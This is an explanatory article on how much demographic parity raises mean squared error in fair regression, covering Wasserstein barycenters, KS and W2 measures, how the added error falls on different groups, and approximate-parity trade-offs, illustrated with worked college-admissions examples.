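# The cost of demographic parity in regression: how much prediction error rises, on which data and with which learners

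## What demographic parity asks of a regression model, and how its cost is measured

A regression model predicts a number, such as a salary, a crime rate or a grade average, from recorded features of a person or place. A model trained on real records usually produces different distributions of predictions for different races or genders. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the fairness requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. The variable that defines the groups is called the protected attribute. Imposing parity usually makes predictions less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is the cost of parity.

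Most early research on algorithmic fairness dealt with classification, where a model outputs yes or no. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, argued that numerical predictions need their own treatment, because the people who make decisions mostly work with scores and resist tools that make the decision for them. In one of their examples, a college predicts each applicant's first-year grade average. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the applicants fall into two groups, A and B.

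### Squared error and the regression function

The usual measure of such a model's error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and recorded outcome. Suppose that applicants from one group with the same school grades and test scores go on to earn averages of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, equally often. Predicting the mean, 3.0, for all of them gives an MSE of 0.107, the lowest possible for a single prediction. Predicting 3.2 gives 0.147.

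The regression function, $f^*(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,S=s]$, where $Y$ is the outcome, returns this mean for every file $x$ and group $s$. It has the lowest MSE of any predictor. It still makes errors because applicants with identical files get different grades, and no model given only the file can remove that noise.

In the example the worse prediction missed the mean by 0.2 and raised the MSE by 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. The same thing happens in general. For any predictor $g$ that uses only $x$ and $s$,

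$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the noise, which does not depend on $g$. The most accurate fair predictor is therefore the fair predictor closest to $f^*$, which is how *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) restates the problem. Parity raises the mean squared error by the average squared difference between this predictor's predictions and those of $f^*$.

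In practice $f^*$ is unknown, so analysts estimate it with a base learner, an ordinary regression method such as ridge regression or a random forest, and apply the fairness constraint to the estimate. Every measured increase in error therefore combines the effect of parity itself with errors from the base learner and the fairness algorithm.

### Parity at every cut-off

Suppose the college's model makes these predictions for four applicants from each group:

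| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Highest | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

A predictor $g$ satisfies demographic parity if, for every value $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=A)=\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=B).$$

With more than two groups, the equality must hold for every pair. Equivalently, the prediction must be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so an applicant's predicted grade alone gives no information about the applicant's group.

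Because the equality holds at every $t$, the share of each group above any given value is also the same. If, after building the model, the college decides to admit everyone above 3.1, or to offer tutoring to everyone below 2.2, it will pick the same proportion of A and of B. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at another. In the table, a cut-off of 2.5 admits three applicants from each group, but a cut-off of 3.1 admits two from A and none from B. Jiang and colleagues call parity at every cut-off "strong" demographic parity.

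An institution may want demographic parity for several reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists simplicity and transparency among its attractions, and US employment guidelines already compare selection rates between groups (the "four-fifths rule"). The institution may also suspect that past discrimination has distorted its recorded outcomes. Critics raise two objections, which *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) credits to Hardt and co-workers. The first is that parity constrains groups but does not protect individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that parity can hold while particular people are treated blatantly unfairly. For example, a college could score group A carefully, give group B random scores drawn from the same distribution, and still satisfy parity. The second objection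 is that parity forbids even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' real outcomes differ. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) add in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that it distorts parts of the distribution that were not a concern.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse with parity

Mean parity requires only that the average prediction be the same in every group. In the table the averages are 3.0 for A and 2.6 for B, so adding 0.4 to every prediction in group B achieves it. Group B's predictions are then 2.4, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. But a cut-off of 3.5 still admits one applicant from A and none from B, and a cut-off of 2.9 admits two from A and three from B.

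Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, defend the weaker requirement of equal average predictions across groups for cases where the worry is a systematic shift in the average, such as credit scores and recommended salaries. Full parity also constrains the spread, tails and shape of the distribution, which they argue can reduce accuracy when the averages already agree. Their position seems right when people use the prediction as an amount, but it is much weaker for a college that admits by cut-off, since mean parity does not guarantee that similar shares of each group will be above the cut-off.

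*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) distinguishes "weak" demographic parity, which is equality of averages, from "strong" demographic parity, which is equality of distributions. Other papers use "demographic parity" for either one, so a small reported increase in error may apply only to equality of averages.

Bounded group loss is a condition on errors. It requires that the expected loss within each group stay below a chosen level $\zeta$:

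$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,g)\mid S=s]\le\zeta\quad\text{for every group } s,$$

where $\ell$ is, for instance, the squared error. The two conditions can come apart completely. If group B's real grades are lower and a model predicts every grade exactly, the loss is zero in both groups and parity fails. If a model predicts 2.8 for everybody, parity holds exactly and the loss may be large in both. The remedies differ too. When a group's loss is too high, Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data on that group or finding more informative features for it. Neither step need bring the groups' predictions any closer together, and better features can push them further apart.

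Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs does not ensure parity. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and gives the standard reason it fails, redundant encoding, which means that other features carry the same information. Suppose the college's model uses only the applicant's high school, and predicts 3.2 for one school and 2.6 for another. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B attended the first school, a cut-off of 3.0 admits 80% of A and 30% of B. Some methods for achieving parity need the protected attribute as an input, because they adjust each prediction according to the applicant's rank within their group.

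### Measuring how far a model is from parity

Exact parity is rare, so researchers measure the size of the violation, and most papers use one of two measures. Both are based on the cumulative distribution function, $F_s(t)$, which is the share of group $s$ with predictions at or below $t$. In the original table, $F_A(3.0)=0.5$ and $F_B(3.0)=1$. Conversely, the quantile function $Q_s(u)$ takes a share $u$ and returns the smallest value $t$ for which $F_s(t)\ge u$, so $Q_A(0.5)=2.8$ and $Q_B(0.5)=2.6$.

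The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves:

$$\mathrm{KS}=\sup_t|F_A(t)-F_B(t)| .$$

The KS distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For the eight applicants, the gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.25 or less almost everywhere but reaches its maximum of 0.5 between 3.0 and 3.2, so the KS distance is 0.5. This is the largest difference in selection rates that any admissions cut-off could produce.

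The Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) compares values at the same rank. Its general definition considers every way of pairing the members of one distribution with those of the other and takes the pairing with the smallest average squared difference. For distributions of single numbers the best pairing matches lowest with lowest and highest with highest, as Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) explain in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. This gives

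$$W_2=\left(\int_0^1\big(Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)\big)^2\,du\right)^{1/2}.$$

The gaps in the table are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their squares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.18, so W2 is the square root of 0.18, or 0.42 grade points. The 0.18 is the sum of 0.16, the square of the 0.4 difference between the group averages, and 0.02 for the remaining difference in shape. Adding 0.4 to everyone in group B, as in the mean-parity example, removes the 0.16 and leaves the 0.02. This reduces W2 to 0.14, while KS only halves, to 0.25.

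If the college moves to a scale from 0 to 8, every prediction doubles. Group A then has 4.8, 5.6, 6.4 and 7.2, and group B has 4.0, 5.2, 5.6 and 6.0. Each cut-off doubles too, so it still separates the same applicants, and KS stays at 0.5. The gaps between matching ranks double, so W2 doubles to 0.85. The two measures also differ in Zhao's limiting case, where the outcome is $c$ for one group and 0 for the other. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcomes is then $c$, while the KS distance is 1 however small $c$ is.

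KS values are comparable between a data set of crime rates and one of school grades, while W2 values are comparable only if the outcomes are put on a common scale. But KS doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. If a model predicts a grade of 3.00 for everyone in A and 3.01 for everyone in B, KS is at its maximum of 1, while W2 is only 0.01 grade points. If the two groups' predictions match except for 1% of applicants, whose predictions differ by 3 points, KS can be as low as 0.01 while W2 is 0.3.

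W2 has a decisive advantage for studying how much parity raises error because it is based on squared differences, as MSE is. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, prefer a measure built on W2 for this reason. The smallest increase in MSE that parity requires is a weighted sum of squared W2 distances. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove that the KS gaps shrink as their measure approaches zero, provided the predictions are not too densely concentrated at single values (as they are in the 3.00 and 3.01 example).

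Published KS figures are also hard to compare because papers measure the gap differently. Chzhen and colleagues report the largest gap between any two groups. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, which gives a smaller gap because the population includes the group itself. With two groups of equal size, the gap is exactly half as large. For the eight applicants, it would be 0.5 between the groups and 0.25 against the whole population.

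### Three ways of reporting the cost

Suppose the college's unconstrained model has an MSE of 0.20. The college tries two fair methods on the same base learner and gets an MSE of 0.25 with method P and 0.26 with method Q. How much does parity raise the MSE under method Q?

| | Grades from 0 to 4 | Same grades rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, unconstrained | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| MSE, method P | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
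| MSE, method Q | 0.26 | 0.0163 |
| Absolute rise, method Q | 0.06 | 0.0038 |
| Percentage rise over unconstrained | 30% | 30% |
| Percentage rise over method P | 4% | 4% |

The absolute rise in MSE suits theory because the noise cancels out of it. Chzhen and Schreuder define the risk of a predictor as its average squared distance from the regression function, which is this rise. However, the rise depends on the units. Dividing every grade by 4 divides the MSE by 16, which shrinks a rise of 0.06 to 0.0038. Agarwal and colleagues also plot an absolute rise, which they call "relative" loss because they subtract the smallest loss among the baseline methods. They define squared loss with a factor of one half, so a rise in that loss is half the rise in MSE. Charpentier and colleagues instead give the root mean squared distance between the fair predictions and the unconstrained ones. For method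 Q, that distance would be about 0.24 grade points if the unconstrained model were the true regression function.

The percentage rise has no units, so it is easier to compare across data sets. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, use a version called the price of fairness, which is the MSE of the constrained model divided by the MSE of the unconstrained one. Method Q's price of fairness would be 1.3. Their fairness penalties differ from demographic parity, but the ratio works for any constraint. They caution that the ratio measures how much error rises when unfairness is cut to a given fraction of its starting level, so a model that was very unfair to begin with can have a low price of fairness and still end up less fair than a model with a high one.

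The percentage increase in error also depends on how noisy the outcome is. If the college found better features and brought its unconstrained MSE down to 0.10, and parity still added 0.06, the increase would go from 30% to 60% even though parity's effect on the predictions hadn't changed. Testing whether stronger base learners reduce parity's effect on error therefore requires both the absolute and percentage increases, because a stronger learner shrinks the percentage's denominator. The percentage is also smaller when error is measured as root mean squared error, where method Q's 30% rise in MSE becomes a 14% rise.

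The rise in error over another fair method helps in choosing an algorithm, but it leaves out most of the error that parity adds, because both methods' errors already include it. That is why method Q's rise looks so small, at 4%. The comparison can also overstate the added error if the competing method is accurate because it has done little to achieve parity. Chzhen and colleagues report that on records from a US youth survey, their method's MSE was about 30% higher than that of the most accurate fair competitor (0.203 against 0.156), but the competitor's KS distance was still 0.50, compared with 0.09 for theirs.

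## The smallest possible rise in error, and how it is shared between groups

Parity makes predictions less accurate even if the college knows the regression function exactly and may use each applicant's group when it predicts. In 2020 two teams independently worked out the minimum loss. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues proved that

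$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2=\min_{\nu}\sum_{s}p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Here $p_s$ is group $s$'s share of the population, $\mu_s$ is the distribution of $f^*$ within that group, and $\nu$ is any distribution of predictions that the groups might share. The left side is the rise in error that parity requires. The right side measures how far apart the groups' predictions are under $f^*$, and Chzhen and Schreuder call it the unfairness of $f^*$, or $U(f^*)$. The minimizing $\nu$ is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' distributions, which is analogous to a weighted average of numbers.

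The outcome $Y$ does not appear on the right side of the equality, so an analyst who has $f^*$ can compute the smallest possible rise in error from the group shares and the predictions, without knowing what grades anyone went on to get. Later work has built on the equality, including *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which starts from it to handle fairness constraints based on causality.

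### Why the cheapest adjustment matches ranks

The noise adds the same amount to every predictor's error, so the rise in MSE is $\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2$, the average squared change in the predictions. Taking the groups one at a time, this equals

$$\sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-g)^2\mid S=s\big].$$

A fair predictor $g$ gives every group the same distribution of predictions, $\nu$. Each person in group $s$ has an old prediction, from $\mu_s$, and a new one, from $\nu$, and $g$ determines how these are paired. Since $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$ is the smallest average squared difference over all such pairings, group $s$ adds at least $p_sW_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$ to the error. Summing over groups shows that the rise in error for any fair predictor is at least the right side of the theorem.

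We still need a fair predictor that reaches this bound. Suppose two applicants from the same group have old predictions $a<b$ and must receive the new predictions $c<d$, one each. If the lower applicant gets $c$ and the higher one gets $d$, the squared changes add up to $(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2$. Swapping the new predictions raises this total by $2(b-a)(d-c)$. For example, with old predictions of 2.4 and 2.8 and new ones of 2.2 and 2.7, the total is 0.05 in the original order and 0.45 when swapped. The adjustment with the smallest total therefore keeps the order within each group, giving a person at rank $u$ in their group the value at rank $u$ of $\nu$.

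The college can then choose $\nu$ one rank at a time. At rank $u$ the groups' old predictions are $Q_1(u)$, $Q_2(u)$ and so on, and all of them have to move to a single value. The value with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances is the weighted mean, $\bar Q(u)=\sum_sp_sQ_s(u)$. These means never decrease as $u$ increases, because no $Q_s$ does, so together they form a valid quantile function, which is the barycenter's. This gives a simpler formula for the cost:

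$$U(f^*)=\int_0^1\sum_sp_s\big(Q_s(u)-\bar Q(u)\big)^2du .$$

In words, the cost is the variance between groups at each rank, averaged over all ranks.

Suppose that the college's eight predictions come from $f^*$ and that groups A and B are the same size:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Fair prediction | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Second | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
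| Third | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Highest | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.09 |

The squared changes average 0.045. If the unconstrained MSE is 0.20, no method can reach exact parity with an MSE below 0.245. Methods P and Q in the earlier example had MSEs of 0.25 and 0.26. If both reached exact parity, 0.045 of each rise was unavoidable, and the rest, 0.005 for P and 0.015 for Q, was avoidable.

The equality holds for the regression function but can fail for a trained model $h$ that only approximates that function. $U(h)$ is still the smallest average squared change that makes $h$ fair. But if the model's errors are correlated with those changes, the MSE rises by more or less than $U(h)$, and it can even fall. For example, if a badly fitted model underpredicts everyone in group B, raising group B's predictions to achieve parity also moves them closer to the truth.

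### Same rank, same prediction

The optimal fair predictor is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

To compute it, the college uses $F_s$ to turn an applicant's old prediction into a rank within their own group. It then averages the predictions at that rank across all groups, weighting each group by its share. The group B applicant with a prediction of 2.8 ranks third of four. The third-ranked applicant in group A has 3.2, so both get a new prediction of 3.0.

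Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. Suppose a minority candidate's market salary is \$40,000, and a majority candidate at the same rank earns \$60,000. If the minority is a quarter of the population, both should get \$55,000. The pair then costs the employer \$110,000 instead of \$100,000, and Chzhen and colleagues point out that such a pair always costs more when the majority candidate was better paid. The total payroll stays the same, because there are three majority employees for each minority employee, and each of the three loses \$5,000 while the minority employee gains \$15,000. Chzhen and Schreuder prove more generally that the optimal fair predictor leaves the population's average prediction unchanged.

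They also note that it preserves order within each group. This partly answers the objection that a college could satisfy parity by scoring group A carefully and group B at random. Drawing group B's predictions at random from the fair distribution in the table would raise the average squared change in group B from 0.045 to 0.345, so a college that wants the lowest MSE under parity has no reason to do it.

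The fair predictions do not always preserve order between groups. In the table, one applicant in group A and one in group B both start with a prediction of 2.8. The applicant in group A ranked second from the bottom of that group and gets a fair prediction of 2.7, while the applicant in group B ranked third from the bottom and gets 3.0. Anyone who believes that $f^*$ measures merit will object to this. The usual defence is that the groups' recorded outcomes differ for reasons that the college should not reproduce, in which case rank within the group may be the better guide.

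### Ties and heavy tails

The theorem needs two conditions on the distribution of $f^*$ in each group. Its variance must be finite, and it must have no atoms, meaning single values that a positive share of the group receives. (Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues assume a density, which is slightly stronger than having no atoms.)

Atoms are common in practice. A small decision tree, for example, gives the same prediction to everyone in the same leaf. Suppose that $f^*$ is 2.8 for everyone in group A, while half of group B has 2.4 and the other half 3.2. If the groups are of equal size, the barycenter has half its mass at 2.6 and half at 3.0. In group B, the college can move the predictions of 2.4 to 2.6 and those of 3.2 to 3.0. In group A, all the applicants are tied, so it must hold a lottery to decide who gets 2.6 and who gets 3.0. The MSE then rises by 0.04. If the college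 won't hold a lottery and nothing else in the files separates the tied applicants, everyone in A must get the same prediction, and parity requires that everyone in B get it too. The best single prediction is 2.8, which raises the MSE by 0.08, twice as much as with the lottery.

Le Gouic and colleagues cover this case by allowing random predictors. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number, about 0.00001, to each prediction. They suggest that noise this small does not harm the base learner's accuracy. That is true, but the noise can still determine whether an applicant in the example gets 2.6 or 3.0, which an institution may find harder to defend than a somewhat higher MSE. Atoms cause no problem when they cover the same ranks in each group, as in the college's table, where each value belongs to exactly a quarter of its group.

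The finite-variance condition matters for quantities such as wealth, where a few people have very large values. If group A's predictions are 10% higher than group B's at every rank, the gap grows with the predictions. If the predictions have infinite variance, the average squared gap is infinite, and so is the smallest possible rise in error. Any sample would still give a finite estimate, but a handful of the largest predictions would determine it. Grades and rates on a bounded scale always meet the condition.

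The theorem also lets $g^*$ be any function of the file and the group. An institution that insists on a particular kind of model, such as a linear one, may see a larger rise in error because that kind may not include the best adjustment. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) shows that when the features are normally distributed and $f^*$ is linear in each group, the optimal fair predictor is also linear in each group, so the problem doesn't arise.

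### Two groups: the gap in averages and the difference in shape

With two groups, of shares $p$ and $1-p$, the formula becomes very simple. At each rank the fair prediction is $pQ_1+(1-p)Q_2$. The first group's predictions therefore move by $(1-p)(Q_2-Q_1)$ and the second group's by $p(Q_1-Q_2)$. Squaring these, averaging over ranks and weighting by group share gives

$$p(1-p)^2W_2^2+(1-p)p^2W_2^2=p(1-p)\,W_2^2,$$

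where $W_2$ is the distance between the two groups' distributions of $f^*$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for groups of equal size, so the cost is never more than a quarter of $W_2^2$. For a minority of 1% it is about a hundredth of $W_2^2$, however badly the two distributions differ.

An identity from Wang and colleagues shows what happens if the institution picks some other common distribution, with quantile function $Q$. The rise in MSE is then

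$$p(1-p)\,W_2^2+\int_0^1\big(\bar Q(u)-Q(u)\big)^2du .$$

The second term is the extra error from giving both groups a shared distribution of predictions other than the barycenter. If the college leaves group A alone and raises group B to match it, this term is 0.045, and the total rise in error doubles to 0.09.

$W_2^2$ itself splits into parts. *Fair* or not, any two distributions of single numbers with means $m_1,m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ satisfy

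$$W_2^2=(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2+2\sigma_1\sigma_2(1-\rho),$$

as *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two groups' predictions at matching ranks, which *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the quantile correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the distributions differ only in mean and standard deviation, as two normal distributions do. Beyond the 0.16 from the averages, the college's $W_2^2$ contains 0.005 from the standard deviations and 0.015 from the remaining difference in shape.

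The first term has a useful property. Within each group, $f^*$ has the same average as the recorded outcomes, so $m_1-m_2$ is simply the gap in average outcomes. Better features and stronger learners cannot change it. Whatever the college adds to its files, the minimum cost of parity is at least

$$p(1-p)\times(\text{gap in average recorded outcomes})^2 .$$

Mean parity also raises the error by exactly this amount, because shifting each group's predictions by a constant equalizes the two averages while adding the least error. In the college's case, mean parity raises the error by 0.04 and full parity by 0.045, so matching the rest of the distribution adds only 0.005.

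One of Chzhen and colleagues' data sets covers 1,994 US communities, with violent-crime rates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They split the communities by the percentage of Black residents into a group of 970 with an average rate of 0.35 and a group of 1,024 with an average of 0.13. For this gap of 0.22, the bound implies that demographic parity would raise the MSE of even a perfect regression function by at least about 0.012.

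In some models, the smallest possible rise in error comes entirely from the gap between the groups' average predictions. Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model in which the features have the same distribution in every group and each group has its own intercept, a constant added to all its predictions. The groups' prediction distributions then differ only in their averages, so $U(f^*)$ is the variance of the intercepts. For three groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the population and intercepts of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the rise in error is 0.036. The optimal fair predictor keeps the effect of the features and replaces the three intercepts with their weighted average, 0.16.

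With more than two groups, the smallest possible rise in error is the sum of $p_sp_t\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_t)$ over all pairs of groups. A small group therefore adds little to the total, even when its predictions are far from those of the other groups.

### Who bears the error

Overall MSE can hide a large rise in error for a minority. Suppose that a minority makes up a quarter of the population and its predictions follow a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, written $N(0.4,0.1^2)$. The majority's predictions follow $N(0.6,0.2^2)$. The shape term is zero, so

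$$W_2^2=(0.6-0.4)^2+(0.2-0.1)^2=0.05,$$

and the cost of parity is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34\times0.05=0.0094$. Of this, 0.0075 comes from the gap in means and 0.0019 from the gap in standard deviations.

The barycenter is the normal distribution $N(0.55,0.175^2)$, whose mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of the groups' means and standard deviations. The minority's mean has to move by 0.15 and its standard deviation by 0.075, giving an average squared change of $0.15^2+0.075^2=0.028$. The majority's mean has to move by 0.05 and its standard deviation by 0.025, giving an average squared change of 0.003. The minority's error therefore rises nine times as much per person as the majority's.

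With two groups, the barycenter lies on the shortest path between their distributions, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains. Each group moves a fraction of that path equal to the other group's share. A minority of 25% moves three quarters of the way and the majority one quarter, so the minority's squared error rises nine times as much per person. In general this ratio is $((1-p)/p)^2$, where $p$ is the minority's share. For a minority of 10%, the ratio is 81, and the minority accounts for 90% of the total rise.

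Demographic parity can push one group's error above a limit that the unconstrained model met. If the noise has a variance of 0.02 in both groups, the unconstrained MSE is 0.02 in each. Under parity it rises to 0.048 for the minority and 0.023 for the majority. The unconstrained model therefore meets a bounded-group-loss limit of 0.03 in both groups, but the model under parity exceeds it for the minority.

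A larger rise in error is not always a larger harm, though. In this example parity raises the minority's average prediction from 0.40 to 0.55. If the prediction is a salary offer, most of the minority gains from the same changes that make its predictions less accurate. If it is an insurance premium, most of the minority pays more and is also priced less accurately. The effect also varies within the minority. The 2.3rd percentile is 0.2 in both groups, and minority members below that point see their predictions fall, while the prediction for someone two standard deviations above the minority's mean rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

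Squared error makes the split less uneven because it penalizes large changes heavily. Le Gouic and colleagues note that similar results hold for other measures of distance from $f^*$. With absolute distance, the best common value at each rank is the weighted median of the groups' predictions. For two groups of unequal size, this is always the majority's prediction, so only the minority's predictions would change, and they would change by the full difference between the groups.

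### Changing the weights

An institution that dislikes this division can give the groups different weights. Chzhen and Schreuder state their version of the theorem for any weights $w_s$ that sum to one, using them both in the average squared change and in the barycenter. They compare three choices. Proportional weights are the population shares used so far. Equal weights count each group once, whatever its size. Inverse weights are proportional to $1/p_s$, so they favour the smaller group. In the normal example these give the minority a weight of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4:

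| Weights | Common distribution | Average squared change, minority | Average squared change, majority | Rise in ordinary MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $N(0.55,0.175^2)$ | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.0094 |
| Equal | $N(0.50,0.150^2)$ | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Inverse | $N(0.45,0.125^2)$ | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.0219 |

Equal weights make the rise in error the same for both groups, but the total rise is one third higher. Inverse weights reverse the original division between the groups and more than double the total. Both figures follow from Wang and colleagues' identity, which gives the rise in ordinary MSE as $\big(p(1-p)+(w-p)^2\big)W_2^2$, where $w$ is the minority's weight in the barycenter and $p$ is its share of the population.

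The weights also determine the predictions each group receives. Chzhen and Schreuder describe proportional weights as pushing the minority towards the majority, inverse weights as pushing the majority towards the minority, and equal weights as a compromise. When high predictions are desirable, the minority therefore gains less from weights that keep its predictions more accurate. Inverse weights keep them most accurate, but raise their average only from 0.40 to 0.45.

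Equal weights also change total pay. In this example, the average salary over the whole population would fall from 0.55 to 0.50. Chzhen and Schreuder suggest that with equal weights an employer need not increase its salary budget. That is right if the budget counts each group's average once, but the actual payroll also depends on how many people are in each group. Only proportional weights are sure to keep the payroll fixed.

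A published value of $U$ also depends on the weights used to compute it. Here $U$ is 0.0094 under both inverse and proportional weights, but under inverse weights the ordinary MSE rises by 0.0219. The choice of weights is a policy decision, which Chzhen and Schreuder leave to the application. For a report on accuracy across the population, the natural default is to use proportional weights and also give the rise in error for each group.

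### Equal changes without using the group

Equal weights make error rise by the same amount in each group, but only if the predictor may use the protected attribute. In a separate note, Chzhen and Schreuder construct a predictor that uses only the file $x$ and satisfies parity. Its average squared difference from $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the most accurate predictor that doesn't use the group, is still the same in both groups.

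The method compares how common each file is in the two groups. Files that are equally common in both keep their old predictions. If a file is more common in group A, the excess becomes part of group A's surplus. Group B has a surplus of the same total size. The method ranks the files in each surplus by $f^*(x)$ and gives each file the average of the two surpluses' predictions at its rank. This produces parity because the two surpluses now have the same distribution of predictions, and the rest of the two groups was identical from the start.

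In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B attended the first of two high schools. Suppose that, in both groups, predictions are spread evenly from 3.0 to 3.4 at the first school and from 2.4 to 2.8 at the second. Group A's surplus is then entirely in the first school and group B's is entirely in the second. The method lowers every prediction at the first school by 0.3 and raises those at the second by 0.3. Predictions at both schools now run from 2.7 to 3.1, so parity holds, and the average squared change is 0.09 in each group.

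The 30% of group B who attended the first school lose 0.3 points because their files look like those of group A, even though group B already had the lower average. Chzhen and Schreuder consider this a critical flaw. A predictor without access to the group must rely on what the file reveals about it, so a minority member who resembles the majority may end up worse off. Chzhen and Schreuder conclude that the method is unsuitable for real use and that allowing a separate rule for each group would remove the problem. The school example supports them. If the groups are the same size and group membership adds no information about grades beyond the file, the optimal predictor that uses the group lowers no predictions in group B. Its average squared change is 0.030 in each group, a third of the change for the predictor that does not use the group.

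The method equalizes only the groups' distances from $f^*(x)$. Since $f^*(x)$ may be more accurate for one group than for the other, the groups' actual MSEs need not rise equally. Chzhen and Schreuder left open whether another predictor without access to the group could satisfy parity with a smaller error. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) later reformulated this question as a different barycenter problem.

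## How the cost falls when parity is only approximate

Few institutions need the groups' predictions to match exactly. A college that accepts a small gap avoids a large part of the rise in error. The amount depends on how it measures the gap.

### Cutting unfairness to a fraction of its original value

Chzhen and Schreuder study predictors $g$ that satisfy $U(g)\le\alpha\,U(f^*)$ for some chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=0$ requires exact parity, and $\alpha=1$ requires nothing. They prove that the most accurate predictor under this constraint is

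$$g_\alpha=\sqrt\alpha\,f^*+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,g^* ,$$

a weighted average of the regression function and the optimal fair predictor $g^*$.

To see where the square root comes from, give $f^*$ a weight of $t$ and $g^*$ a weight of $1-t$. At rank $u$, group $s$ then receives $tQ_s(u)+(1-t)\bar Q(u)$, so its distance from the common value $\bar Q(u)$ is $t$ times what it was. $U$ averages the squares of these distances, so it falls to $t^2U(f^*)$, and meeting the constraint exactly requires $t=\sqrt\alpha$. Every prediction has meanwhile moved a fraction $1-t$ of the way to its fair value. The rise in MSE is therefore

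$$(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,U(f^*).$$

No other predictor that meets the constraint does better. The distance between two predictors here is the root mean squared difference of their predictions. If $g$ meets the constraint $U(g)\le\alpha U(f^*)$, an adjustment of size at most $\sqrt{\alpha U(f^*)}$ makes it fully fair. By the barycenter theorem, every fully fair predictor is at least $\sqrt{U(f^*)}$ away from $f^*$. The triangle inequality then implies that $g$ is at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)\sqrt{U(f^*)}$ from $f^*$. Squaring this distance gives the same cost.

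For the college, where full parity raises the MSE by 0.045:

| $\alpha$ | Weight on $f^*$ | Share of the full cost | Rise in MSE | Remaining W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 46.8% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.045 | 0 |

Removing the first half of the unfairness adds 8.6% of the error that full parity would add, while removing the last tenth adds 53%. The prediction for the top applicant in group A shows why. Full parity lowers it from 3.6 to 3.3. The first 0.03 of the move adds 0.0009 to the squared change, and the last 0.03 adds 0.0171, 19 times as much. Early moves also reduce unfairness more. Moving every prediction the first tenth of the way to its fair value removes 19% of the unfairness, while moving it the last tenth of the way removes only 1%.

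Because $U$ is in squared units, halving it leaves 71% of the gap at every rank, so the difference between the college's group averages only falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Halving that difference requires $\alpha=0.25$ and adds 25% of the error that exact parity adds, compared with 8.6% for halving $U$.

Chzhen and Schreuder point out that an analyst needs only one number, $U(f^*)$, to draw the whole trade-off. A college that has an unconstrained model and a fully fair one can reach any point in between by taking a weighted average of their outputs. Like the fully fair predictions, the averaged ones keep the order within each group and the population's average.

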